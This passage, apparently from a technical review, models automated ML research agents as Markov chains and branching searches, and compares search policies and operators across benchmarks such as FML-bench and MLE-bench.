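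This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because the checks hardly differed. The two laxer levels chose the same candidate in 199 of 200 pairs, and in the vehicle task the strictest check caught 36.1% of a set of test rules, compared with 34.8% for the laxest. The procedure also took the passing candidate with the best training score instead of the first to pass, so the score mostly determined the choice. The experiment shows that a check can become stricter without getting better at telling good candidates from bad.

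### The loop as a Markov chain

The formula for $S_K$ treats a cycle as a single event, so it can't show what happens when work returns to the middle of one. This can be modeled with an *absorbing Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and some states are *absorbing*, meaning the process never leaves them.

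The model of the bird researcher has two ordinary states. In state H she is starting on a new hypothesis, and in state C she is coding a good one. The absorbing states are success and false acceptance.

| From | To H | To C | Success | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.27 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

A fifth of her hypotheses are good and lead to C. The other 80% are bad. She wrongly accepts 5% of those (0.04 of all hypotheses) and rejects the rest (0.76). From C, she codes the idea correctly and recognises the success with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. If she overlooks the success, or a bug spoils the experiment and she rejects the result, she returns to H with a new hypothesis.

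The moves between ordinary states form a matrix $Q$, and the *fundamental matrix* $N$ gives the expected number of visits to each state before the project ends:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.76 & 0.20 \\ 0.27 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = (I - Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.38 & 1.08 \\ 1.45 & 1.29 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The top row describes a project that starts in H. It passes through H 5.38 times on average and through C 1.08 times. Each visit to C succeeds with probability 0.72, so the project succeeds with probability $1.08 \times 0.72 \approx 0.774$, which is the same ceiling as before. If $R$ is the column of success probabilities, here 0 and 0.72, the chance of success within $d$ steps is the entry for the starting state in $(I - Q^d) N R$. This lets a forecaster ask what a larger or smaller budget would achieve. (A step is a move between states, so a cycle that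 passes through C takes two.)

The chain can also describe backtracking. Suppose that when a bug spoils an experiment and she rejects the result, half the time she finds the bug and returns to the code instead of dropping the idea. This moves 0.095 of probability from "C to H" to "C to C". The success rate then rises from 0.774 to 0.790, and the number of hypotheses per project falls from 5.38 to 4.97.

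*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a shortcut for estimating such effects without solving the whole chain again. If a small change adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $Q$, the chance of eventual success changes by approximately the starting state's entry in

$$N \Delta N R$$

The first $N$ counts how often the project reaches the altered step, and $N R$ gives the chance of eventual success from each state, which is 0.929 from C and 0.774 from H. The bug-finding habit should therefore add about $1.08 \times 0.095 \times (0.929 - 0.774) = 0.016$ to the project's chance of success, which matches the full calculation. Suppose she also becomes slightly better at rejecting bad hypotheses, so that the false-acceptance probability from H falls from 0.04 to 0.03 and the other 0.01 goes back to H. The shortcut gives $5.38 \times 0.01 \times 0.774 = 0.042$. This change is less than a ninth as large as the first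 but has more than twice the effect, because a project passes through H five times as often and a false acceptance can't be undone.

Using the method on an AI agent requires estimating the chain from *traces*, the step-by-step records of its runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step is a retry, then groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". It counts the moves between states, adding one to every count so that a move missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero. It uses two tests to judge whether to trust the result. The first compares the predicted and observed times to success, and the second checks whether the last two states predict the next step better than the last state alone.

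In the main trial, the researchers used Markov chains to simulate 400 runs for each of seven agent designs. For each design, they fitted a chain to half of the runs and used it to predict the rest. The predicted and observed curves of success over time differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, and all seven chains passed both tests. The trial shows that the procedure can recover a chain where one exists, but it did not test whether real agents behave like Markov chains.

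To check the tests themselves, the researchers simulated 15 sets of runs in which the next step depended on the previous two states. The test of success times accepted all 15 sets, and the other test rejected all 15. A model can therefore predict when agents finish and still be wrong about how they move from step to step.

The bird researcher's chain separates good hypotheses from bad ones, but a trace records only what she did. Her work on both kinds would appear as "coding", so the fitted probabilities would mix the two.

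### Folding the loop back into a pipeline

A defender of the pipeline model can reply that the model already accounts for loops. A coding score measured after debugging reflects the effect of debugging, and the same could be true of every other loop in a project.

For a loop that stays inside one stage, the reply is correct. Suppose that each of her coding attempts is correct and passes her tests with probability 0.8, has a bug that the tests miss with probability 0.05, and fails the tests with probability 0.15. If she allows herself three attempts and keeps the first that passes, the stage produces correct code with probability

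$$(1 - 0.15^3) \times \frac{0.8}{0.85} \approx 0.94$$

and that number can go into the product. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a general version. If a stage rejects a candidate with probability at most $\rho$, allows $R$ attempts and has an error rate of at most $\alpha$ among accepted candidates, then a chain of $N$ stages comes out entirely correct with probability at least

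$$\left[(1 - \rho^R)(1 - \alpha)\right]^N$$

The stages don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier stages being right. Retries make a stage less likely to run out of attempts before a candidate passes the check, but they don't change $\alpha$, the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong. A stage's reliability therefore can't exceed $1 - \alpha$. In the paper's example of 100 stages with up to 12 attempts each, where half of all candidates fail the check, an $\alpha$ of 0.0002 gives an overall reliability of at least 0.956. With an $\alpha$ of 1%, the same bound is only about 0.36.

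The proof requires that rejected attempts leave no trace and that later stages never reopen earlier ones. Research often breaks the second condition. It is then easy to make the mistake of giving every stage its own ten attempts. If we again ignore false acceptance, the bird researcher would almost certainly code something correctly in ten cycles and recognise at least one success in ten. The product of the three stage scores would be about $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.893$. The correct value is 0.789, because the good hypothesis, the correct code and the correct reading have to occur in the same cycle. Liu and colleagues prove the same inequality for any task with two independent parts.

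Her chance of success over ten cycles is still a product of three probabilities: that she has at least one good hypothesis, that she then codes at least one of the good ones correctly, and that she then recognises at least one of the resulting successes. The table gives these probabilities for her current share of good hypotheses and for twice that share.

| Factor over ten cycles | 20% good hypotheses | 40% good hypotheses |
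|---|---|---|
| At least one good hypothesis | 0.893 | 0.994 |
| At least one of these coded correctly | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| At least one of these recognised | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Product | 0.789 | 0.967 |

Her coding is equally good in both columns, but the coding factor rises from 0.924 to 0.985 because more good hypotheses give her more chances to code one correctly. The interpretation factor rises for the same reason. The product therefore describes one researcher with one budget, and it can't be used to predict what happens when one skill changes. Someone who updated only the hypothesis factor and kept the old coding and interpretation factors would forecast 0.878 for the better researcher, but the true figure is 0.967. Predicting such changes is the main reason to have a composition model, so the defence fails on this point.

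The dependence becomes stronger when a late check can send work back several steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues analyse an agent that checks its work after every $k$ steps and redoes the whole segment if it finds an error. If each step fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and the check is perfect, the agent needs $(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$ attempts per segment on average. The expected number of times each step is run therefore depends on the reliability of every step in its segment. They tested this with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 16-step arithmetic problems with a program as the perfect checker. With an error rate of 4.9% per step, the formula predicted 1.05, 1.22 and 2.23 attempts for segments of 1, 4 and 16 steps, and the measured averages were 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08. The formula is therefore reliable when the checker is perfect and the steps are uniform.

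*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes an automated project on ocean temperatures that shows the same dependence in research. The system first revised its proposal three times, the most its rules allowed, because the proposal did not meet strict novelty standards. These revisions could be folded into one "hypothesis" score. The hypothesis then failed a formal review twice, so the system went back to the literature review, added 15 sources and produced a proposal that passed. The success of the hypothesis stage therefore depended on how well the system searched the literature, which a pipeline would score as a separate, already completed stage.

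### Agents that remember and repeat themselves

A Markov chain can model these returns, but it assumes that an agent arriving in a state for the fifth time behaves as it did the first time. In practice, an agent's record of its earlier work changes what it does next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that almost every agent framework adds each action and its result to a transcript, and that the model chooses its next action from the whole transcript. Failed actions remain there word for word. Two agents that are both "coding" can therefore have different probabilities of success if their histories differ.

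*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on 300 histories of an agent working on tasks that need many tool calls, comparing each history with a copy that lacked the record of the last completed call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% when it was missing. The agent was at the same point in the same task either way, so a label for its current step would predict the same behaviour in both cases.

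Keeping the full record did not stop the repetition. Chen, Singh and colleagues counted a run as *looping* if the agent at least once repeated an earlier call and got the same answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when it had to summarise the history to save space. Across six models that worked from summaries, looping runs failed 59.5% of the time and other runs 33.4%. Hard tasks may cause both looping and failure, so the difference does not measure the harm from looping. But a repeated call that returns the same answer can't succeed, and it still counts as a full cycle in the formulas.

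The same thing happens at the level of research directions. In the first Meta campaign, the agent tried eight changes to the training procedure without a success before engineers added that direction to a list of things that had not worked and steered the agent to the model's design. Eight failures in a row are not remarkable, since they would occur about a quarter of the time at that campaign's average success rate. But similar ideas are likely to fail together, so eight of them are less likely to include a success than eight unrelated ones.

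The probabilities also change during a run. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that the effectiveness of debugging falls exponentially with each further attempt, and tested whether deleting the conversation and restarting from the problem statement helps. *Rehearse* (2026) found that research agents become less accurate late in a run at predicting which candidates will succeed before running them. The share of successful changes also fell in Safdar and Saadeldin's project. Learning from results can instead raise the success rate of later cycles, as "How a result changes the next hypothesis" describes.

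Going back doesn't always undo a mistake either, although the Markov chain assumes that a researcher who returns to H carries over no earlier errors. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response removed the error from the agent's plans or knowledge. They estimate that restoring the agent to its state just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

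One can repair the model by putting more history into the states. Yang's account of failed attempts does this with one state for an agent that has not yet failed and another for an agent that has. A research model could have separate states for "new hypothesis after one failure" and "new hypothesis after five". If each state included the whole transcript, the Markov assumption would hold for any agent that relies on nothing else, but no state would ever occur twice, so transition probabilities could not be estimated by counting. Each state added to capture memory divides the same traces into smaller samples. Even with only six states, an example in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* estimated the chance of succeeding directly from a "retry" state at 0.034, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

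## Branching and choosing among several directions

In the formulas for repeated cycles, each candidate is either good or bad, and a project succeeds once the researcher accepts a good one. Most ML projects have no such dividing line. The bird researcher wants the highest accuracy she can get, so the outcome depends on her best candidate. Researchers whose candidates are equally good on average can end up with very different best ones.

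### The best of many candidates

The simplest way to use many candidates is *best-of-N*. The researcher produces $N$ of them independently, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected quality of the best one is

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma\, e_N$$

Here $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

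Suppose two assistants suggest changes to the bird program, and we measure the quality of each suggestion by the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The bold assistant's suggestions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so half of them lower accuracy. The careful assistant's suggestions have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Ideas tested | Bold assistant's best | Careful assistant's best |
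|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.55 |

The careful assistant does better when the two are tested on single ideas. With three or more ideas, the bold assistant is more useful because the researcher can discard its harmful ideas. With four or more, adding 0.1 to the spread in quality raises the expected quality of the best idea by more than adding 0.1 to the average does.

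The advantage can disappear if the ideas resemble each other. When the quality of any two ideas has correlation $\rho$, the spread term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. If the bold assistant keeps suggesting versions of one idea, with a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten is worth 0.77, less than the careful assistant's 1.07. The formula also assumes that the researcher can tell which candidate is best. "Errors in the score that guides the search" covers the case where she can't.

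Returns shrink as candidates are added. Going from 10 to 100 raises the expected best score by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73. These gains are still large enough to distort comparisons between research agents. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that the same agents with the same tools score higher under best-of-N than in a single attempt. An apparent gain from a better design may therefore come from more search, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of experiments.

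### Six search policies

Best-of-N generates each candidate without using the results of earlier ones. Most research agents instead build new candidates from old ones, and *AIDE* (2025) describes the basic loop. The agent starts from a base program. A language model proposes a new version, using the base and a summary of past attempts. The agent runs the new version, stores it with its score and a link to its parent, and chooses the next base. When the budget runs out, it returns the program with the highest score.

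Search policies differ mainly in how they choose what to build on next and in what part of the search history they show the language model. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six agents that make these choices differently.

Karpathy's program Autoresearch uses greedy search. Like Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, it keeps a change to its current best program only if the validation score improves. After a crash, it makes a limited number of repairs. The version that Zou and colleagues tested carries forward only the current best program. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy told his followers the next step is for many agents to collaborate, because the current system improves one piece of code along a single path.

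A single path can miss improvements that need two steps. Suppose the bird program scores 91.5%. Switching to a larger network lowers the score to 91%, but training that network for longer raises it to 93%. Greedy search discards the larger network at 91%, so it never reaches 93%.

The AI Scientist v1 writes a batch of ideas at the start and then tests them one after another in separate chains, with a limited number of runs and repairs for each. No idea depends on the results of another.

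The AI Scientist v2 uses best-first tree search. It divides its budget into four stages: 10% for a basic implementation, 20% for tuning settings, 50% for creative research, and 20% for refinement and for tests that remove one part at a time. Within each stage, it always extends the highest-scoring candidate. A language model also keeps a journal of what succeeded and failed, which the agent includes in its prompts for new code. The journal affects the code the model writes but not which candidate the agent extends.

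AIDE begins with several independent drafts. After that, it either improves the working program with the best score in its tree or tries to repair a random crashed one. A draft that crashed early can therefore still become the best program.

AIRA, which Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, built at Meta, can use *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that deliberately spends some effort on candidates that do not look best. Each round has four steps:

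1. Starting from the root of the tree, AIRA moves down to the child with the highest selection score, and repeats this until it reaches a candidate with no children.
2. It asks the language model for several new versions of that candidate (five in Toledo and colleagues' experiments) and tries to repair any that crash.
3. It runs them and records their validation scores.
4. It adds each score to the running average of every ancestor.

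Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the selection score of a child $v$ with parent $u$ is

$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average score of $v$ and everything below it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the agent explores. Suppose a parent has 11 visits and $c$ is 0.25. One child averages 0.80 over eight visits, and another averages 0.72 over two. Their selection scores are 0.937 and 0.994, so AIRA goes to the weaker child, because it knows less about it. If two more visits leave that child's average at 0.72, the stronger child is ahead again. Zhuo's best-fitting rule for the structural-biology laboratories had the same form, an expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty.

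OpenEvolve uses evolutionary search on several separate populations of programs, called islands. Each island has a grid of 25 cells that sorts programs by code length and by how much they differ from others, and each cell keeps only its best program. To make a new program, OpenEvolve picks a parent and has a language model modify it. It takes the parent from an archive of top programs 70% of the time, at random from the island 20% of the time, and from the island with a preference for high scores the remaining 10%. Neighbouring islands periodically exchange their top programs.

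### Six agents on 18 research tasks

Zou and colleagues gave each agent 18 research tasks in ten areas of machine learning, such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. Each task starts from an established method and its published code, and the agent has to improve on that method. Every agent used the same language model (GPT-5.4) and the same code-editing tool, and ran 100 steps per task, each step being one validation run. Each agent attempted each task in three separate rounds, for 324 runs in all. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end, the researchers tested the program with the best validation score once on held-out data.

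Each reported result is the gain over the starting method divided by the distance between the best and worst possible scores. On a task scored by accuracy, a gain of 0.05 means five percentage points. A result below the starting method counts as zero.

The AI Scientist v2 had the highest mean improvement, 0.193, followed by Autoresearch, the simplest of the six systems, at 0.192. AIDE reached 0.178 and OpenEvolve 0.151. The AI Scientist v1, which runs separate chains, and AIRA, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, both had 0.132.

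Results varied widely between rounds. On one task, in which a network must learn new categories without forgetting old ones, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339. Judging by the variation between rounds, the overall means of the top two systems each have a standard error of about 0.01, so the experiment can't show which is better.

The average also combines scores measured on different scales. Three tasks have no natural worst score, so Zou and colleagues used the starting method's score instead. On one of them, making a language model forget certain facts, every agent scored between 0.79 and 0.97, and this task accounts for 41% of The AI Scientist v1's total. Without the three tasks, the leaders are still nearly tied, at 0.162 for Autoresearch and 0.161 for The AI Scientist v2, while The AI Scientist v1 falls to 0.092.

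The poor result of the separate chains is consistent with the idea that feedback helps, but it doesn't show that a lack of feedback was the cause. AIRA passes results from one attempt to the next and did no better overall. About five-sixths of the gap between The AI Scientist v1 and Autoresearch also comes from only two tasks. One of them asks the agent to make a network leak less about its training data. Autoresearch scored 0.575 on that task and The AI Scientist v1 scored 0.008, but AIRA and OpenEvolve also scored almost nothing.

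To compare the search policies fairly, Zou and colleagues replaced each agent's own code editor and removed its literature search, its tools for reading plots and its averaging of several runs within a step. They acknowledge that these changes may make each agent look weaker than its full version. The experiment therefore compares search policies under one set of conditions and doesn't show which complete product is best.

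### When improvements are common and when they are rare

Zou and colleagues explain the near-tie by how common improvements are. If small changes often help, greedy search accumulates them while a broader search spends part of its budget on other directions. If most changes fail, greedy search gets stuck, and a policy that explores several directions has a better chance of making progress.

Branching slows progress when improvements are common. For example, suppose each cycle has a 30% chance of adding one improvement to its line of work, and the budget is 30 cycles. A single line collects nine improvements on average. Three lines of ten cycles average three each, and the best of the three averages about 4.2, less than half as many as the single line.

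To test the idea, the researchers gave each task an *opportunity density*, roughly the size of the gains the agents found for each unit of distance their code moved from the starting program. They split the tasks at the median. Averaging the published results within each half gives the following figures:

| Agent | Search policy | All 18 tasks | 9 tasks with denser gains | 9 tasks with sparser gains |
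|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Drafts, improvements and repairs | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
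| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Autoresearch ranks first on the tasks with denser gains and sixth of seven on the others. This supports the explanation, but there are three reasons for caution.

Opportunity density comes from the agents' own runs, so a task counts as dense partly because agents such as Autoresearch did well on it. It also adds up the sizes of gains, while the explanation is about how often changes help. A task can look sparse because it has little room left for improvement. In one of the nine sparser tasks, the starting method already scored 0.930 out of 1.

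A single task, recognising coloured digits after the link between colour and digit has changed, accounts for about 60% of The AI Scientist v2's lead over Autoresearch on the sparser tasks. The AI Scientist v2's results on that task varied widely between rounds.

The AI Scientist v2 is an awkward example of a policy that keeps several lines open, because within each stage it always extends the best candidate, much as greedy search does. Its advantage on the sparser tasks may come from its journal or its stages instead. OpenEvolve is a better example and also did well on these tasks, but so did AIDE, which mostly improves its best program.

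#### An agent that switches

Zou and colleagues then built AdaptiveSearch, the agent in the first row of the table. It begins like Autoresearch. If its best score, on the same 0-to-1 scale, has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it switches permanently to a broader search. It then works in turn on up to three of its best programs so far. Each program starts a branch, and the first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others. Within a branch, the agent again keeps only improvements. When a branch stalls, the agent checks how much its code has changed and in how many directions, then prompts the language model either to attempt deeper changes or to return to the last direction that worked.

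AdaptiveSearch had the highest mean, 0.208, and was in the top two on both halves of the tasks. It also won the largest share of its head-to-head comparisons with other agents, 58.6%, against 56.2% for each of the two previous leaders.

This support is weaker than it seems because Zou and colleagues designed the agent after seeing how the others did on these 18 tasks, then tested it on the same 18. The check on how far a branch has moved also uses, for each task, the greatest distance any agent had reached in the 324 earlier runs, which a researcher facing a new task would not have. The agent's lead of 0.015 over The AI Scientist v2 is only about as large as the standard error. A test on new tasks, with the thresholds fixed beforehand, would be much more convincing.

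#### Evidence from other kinds of task

In other experiments, too, no policy was best everywhere. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, compared four policies on 12 tasks where the goal was to improve a program's measured performance. Each policy used the same language model to propose changes, kept a pool of 64 candidates and had 500 evaluations, with three runs per task. The policies were greedy search, tree search, evolutionary search and *beam search*, which extends a fixed number of top candidates each round and keeps the best of the results.

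Beam search plateaued fastest on several tasks, such as speeding up image blurring. Evolutionary search did best on tasks where changes often crashed the program, because a population can lose a few members and still continue. On tasks with little room for improvement, all four methods ended with similar results. Tree and evolutionary search often caught up with or overtook beam search later, so the ranking also depended on the budget.

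Yang and Cao's remedy, *fluid search*, runs many greedy chains side by side and gives more of the budget to those that are still improving. Measured by the best score so far, averaged over the whole budget, it did better than every fixed policy and nearly matched choosing the best policy for each task in advance. As with AdaptiveSearch, the observed strengths of the fixed policies inspired the design, and Yang and Cao tested it on the same 12 tasks that had revealed those strengths. But two teams working on different problems both found that a policy that reacts to its own progress can make up for not knowing the kind of task in advance.

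The search policy can also affect what kind of discovery an agent makes. *Arbor* (2026), a study of improving the performance of computer systems, varied only the policy and kept the agent, hardware and records the same. When the agent kept working on one target, it could end up rewriting the program's innermost routines, which it did not reach under broader policies. Sending several workers to different targets at once covered more targets but multiplied the computation by roughly the number of workers.

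The choice of search policy sometimes makes no difference. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) compared greedy search with *simulated annealing*, which occasionally accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end, on tasks of tuning a learning program's settings. Regardless of the policy, the language model proposed settings in the same narrow range, and no run found a different region worth exploring, so simulated annealing had no advantage. The comparison used three runs per condition, but the reasoning is sound. A search policy can only choose among the candidates the generator proposes, so policies perform similarly when those candidates vary little.

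### Diversity of solutions

The best-of-N formula seems to imply that agents with more varied solutions should do better. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, reported that agents whose solutions varied more tended to improve more on several tasks. It measured variety by turning each version of an agent's code into a list of numbers, so that programs with a similar structure lie close together, and calculating how widely the versions scattered around their centre.

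The 2026 study, which covered 18 tasks, did not confirm the earlier finding. The number of distinct solution families per valid step had a correlation of 0.012 with final improvement. The earlier study's scatter measure had a correlation of 0.094, which could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.09). The farthest an agent got from the starting program correlated slightly with improvement (0.115), and agents did a little better when they concentrated their changes in a few directions. Neither the amount of text the language model processed nor the running time predicted success.

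These results don't contradict the formula, because it concerns the spread of candidates' quality, whereas these measures describe the spread of their code. Two very different programs can score the same, and changing one setting can change a score a lot. An agent that builds on earlier results is also not drawing independent candidates.

The correlations are also hard to interpret because they pool runs from all 18 tasks, and the tasks differ far more than the agents do. Over all runs, agents that beat the starting method early tended to finish higher (correlation −0.291 between the step of the first improvement and the final result). On the nine sparser tasks alone, the correlation was practically zero (0.017). Much of the overall pattern may arise only because agents improve both early and a lot on easy tasks. Pooling could also hide a real effect of diversity within each task, which makes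 the absence of an overall link inconclusive.

### The operations that modify candidates

A search policy decides which candidate to work on, and an instruction to the language model then produces the new version. Toledo and colleagues call these instructions *operators*. Examples are "write a first draft", "fix this crash", "improve this program" and "combine these two". Their study, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, varied operators and search policies separately.

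The experiments used 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions, and measured how often an agent's entry would have won a medal. Each attempt lasted 24 hours on one graphics processor. The main language model, DeepSeek R1, was given 20 attempts per task, many more than usual, because rankings based on a few attempts could easily come out in a different order.

With AIDE's operators, greedy search won medals in 39.8% of attempts. Replacing it with Monte Carlo tree search made only a marginal difference, whether the exploration constant was 0, 0.25 or 0.75, and evolutionary search gave no advantage either.

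Then they changed the operators in three ways. The new instructions asked for simple solutions at first and more elaborate ones after several attempts. When the model drafted or improved a program, it saw only earlier attempts that started from the same parent, which was meant to stop it from repeating itself. When it repaired a program, it saw the whole history of that repair so that it would not undo its own fixes. The instructions also encouraged longer reasoning, and the amount of text the model produced roughly doubled.

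With the new operators, greedy search won medals in 45.5% of attempts and Monte Carlo tree search in 47.7%, the best result in the study. Toledo and colleagues conclude that the interplay of policy and operators is critical, but their results are stronger evidence for the importance of operators than of policy. The new operators added 5.7 points under the same greedy policy, and switching to Monte Carlo tree search added about two more. With another language model, o3, the two policies won medals about equally often, although Monte Carlo tree search won more golds.

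The best policy also depended on how long the search ran. Greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search performed clearly differently after three hours, about equally after ten, and differently again after 19. In a 90-hour experiment, both improved together until about hour 50. Monte Carlo tree search then got worse as it overfitted to the validation score, while greedy search kept improving to a peak of about 53% before it also declined.

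AIRA's last place in FML-bench doesn't contradict its success here, because Zou and colleagues replaced part of the system that generated its candidates, gave it a different language model and stopped it after 100 steps. In their runs, AIRA made a third of its gains in the second half of the budget, so a longer budget might have suited it better.

### When the agent does its own searching

The distinction between policy and operator is less clear in newer agents. The language models in the AIRA study could only write a program and wait for the outcome, whereas a *coding agent* can read the data, run code and fix errors within one session.

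*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested whether search policies still matter for strong agents. Each session lasted up to six hours and produced one solution with written notes, and the policy determined which earlier solution, if any, the next session started from. The study compared four policies over 24 hours: always continuing from the latest solution, always continuing from the best one, choosing by a rule with an exploration bonus like AIRA's, and best-of-N, in which every session starts from scratch.

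No policy was significantly better than another. The largest gap between policies was 2.71 percentile points on the human leaderboard, in favour of the exploration rule over best-of-N, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 6.60. Best-of-N started well and then slowed, which may mean that some tasks need refinement as well as fresh attempts. By contrast, switching from a chat-style model to a coding agent made by far the largest difference in the experiments.

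They then removed the policy. In a single session, which they call Malena, the agent ran for the full 24 hours and chose what to try next. It won medals significantly more often than any of the four policies, although its average percentile was not clearly better than that of the two strongest. Brilliantov and colleagues think the agent already searches adaptively. Their records show it alternating between trying unusual techniques and refining what worked, and reusing earlier pieces.

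The comparison with full systems supports the same conclusion. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei, describes an agent that can continue or change direction from its current state or any stored one. It won medals in 70.22% of attempts on all 75 MLE-bench tasks, compared with AIRA's 47.7% on the smaller set. With the same language model, hardware and time, Malena matched or beat ScienceFlow and three other systems in every comparison that used a frontier model. A weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, did slightly better with one of the elaborate systems than with Malena, though the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

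Running three of these agents in parallel brought no clear gain. On a set of 14 tasks, three independent sessions on the same machine won medals in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 55.7% for one session. When the three sessions could send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%. One possible reason is that the messages made their work more alike, which reduces the benefit of three attempts, but the experiment didn't measure this.

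### What a skill is worth

Branching makes a skill's value depend on the task and the search policy. The serial pipeline model can't represent this because it gives each skill a single score.

The task matters because it decides which ideas count as good. The two assistants from the start of the section show this if the bird researcher needs an improvement of a certain size:

| Improvement needed (points) | Good ideas, bold | Good ideas, careful | At least one in ten, bold | At least one in ten, careful |
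|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 8% | 82% | 57% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.03% | 21% | 0.3% |

An examiner who counted any gain as a good idea would give the careful assistant the higher $p_1$, the hypothesis score in the pipeline formula. But that assistant would have almost no chance on a project that needs a gain of two points. The other assistant is more likely to succeed once the required improvement exceeds 0.6, so a hypothesis score measured on easy tasks can rank people wrongly for hard ones. Recording the mean and spread of each assistant's ideas would fix the problem in this example, because those two numbers, unlike a single success rate, give the probability of success at any threshold.

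The policy matters because it determines how much of that spread the researcher can use. Spread doesn't help her if she tests only one idea, but if she tests ten independent ideas, one more unit of spread helps as much as 1.54 more units of average quality.

A forecaster can't treat the search policy as a skill that multiplies performance by a fixed factor, because its effect depends on the task and on the other skills. On FML-bench, moving from Autoresearch to The AI Scientist v2 multiplied the mean improvement by 0.91 on the tasks with denser gains and by 1.9 on those with sparser ones. In the AIRA study, moving from greedy search to Monte Carlo tree search made almost no difference with the old operators and multiplied the medal rate by 1.05 with the new ones.

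A composition model for branching research therefore needs the budget, the policy and the kind of task as inputs, along with the skill scores. When those three stay the same, comparing scores is still reasonable. Zou and colleagues compared language models this way, using Autoresearch as the agent for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final results after 100 steps, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best solutions soonest. A laboratory that could run only a short pilot might reasonably choose Claude Opus 4.6, despite its weaker final results.

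## How a result changes the next hypothesis

Results guide which candidate to extend, and they can also change how promising the untried ideas look. The formulas for repeated cycles leave out this second effect.

### Ruling out explanations

Suppose the bird program does badly on photographs from a new camera. The researcher has ten equally likely explanations, exactly one of which is right, and her tests are always accurate.

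If the researcher checks explanations at random and keeps no notes, each check has a 0.1 probability of finding the right one. By the formula for independent cycles, she needs 10 tests on average.

If she crosses off each explanation that fails, the chance that the next check succeeds rises from 1/10 to 1/9, then to 1/8, and so on. She never needs more than nine tests, because after nine failures only one explanation remains. The average is

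$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 9 + 9}{10} = 5.4$$

She does better still if each test rules out about half of the remaining explanations. Suppose five of the ten concern the photographs and five concern her program. She can run the photographs through another team's program that works well with the same camera. If that program also fails, the problem is in the photographs. She then splits those five explanations into two and three, and keeps dividing them until one is left. Six of the ten explanations take three tests to identify and the other four take four, an average of 3.4.

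The researcher starts with the same ten ideas each time, so a test of how well she proposes hypotheses would give her the same score in all three cases. Using the results cuts her work by two-thirds.

Halving needs reliable tests, though. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, she ends with the right explanation about 70% of the time, because a single wrong result rules it out. Repeating each test until two results agree raises that to about 91% but takes roughly 7.4 tests on average.

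Language models can also gain a lot from their own earlier results. *LabBook* (2026) describes a system that writes and scores 30 programs, one after another. It keeps rewriting a short notebook and can look up the full record of any earlier experiment. On a geometry problem it scored 0.945, while best-of-N, which ignores earlier results, and a version with the notebook but no access to the detailed records both levelled off near 0.633. A version that put every previous program into the model's prompt reached 0.889. Across all nine tasks, that version cost more than twice as much as the notebook system without improving the overall result. The system benefited here from having the details of past experiments and from choosing which of them to read.

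### More rounds or more machines

More machines can't replace more rounds of experiments, because the researcher has to see a result before she can use it to choose the next experiment.

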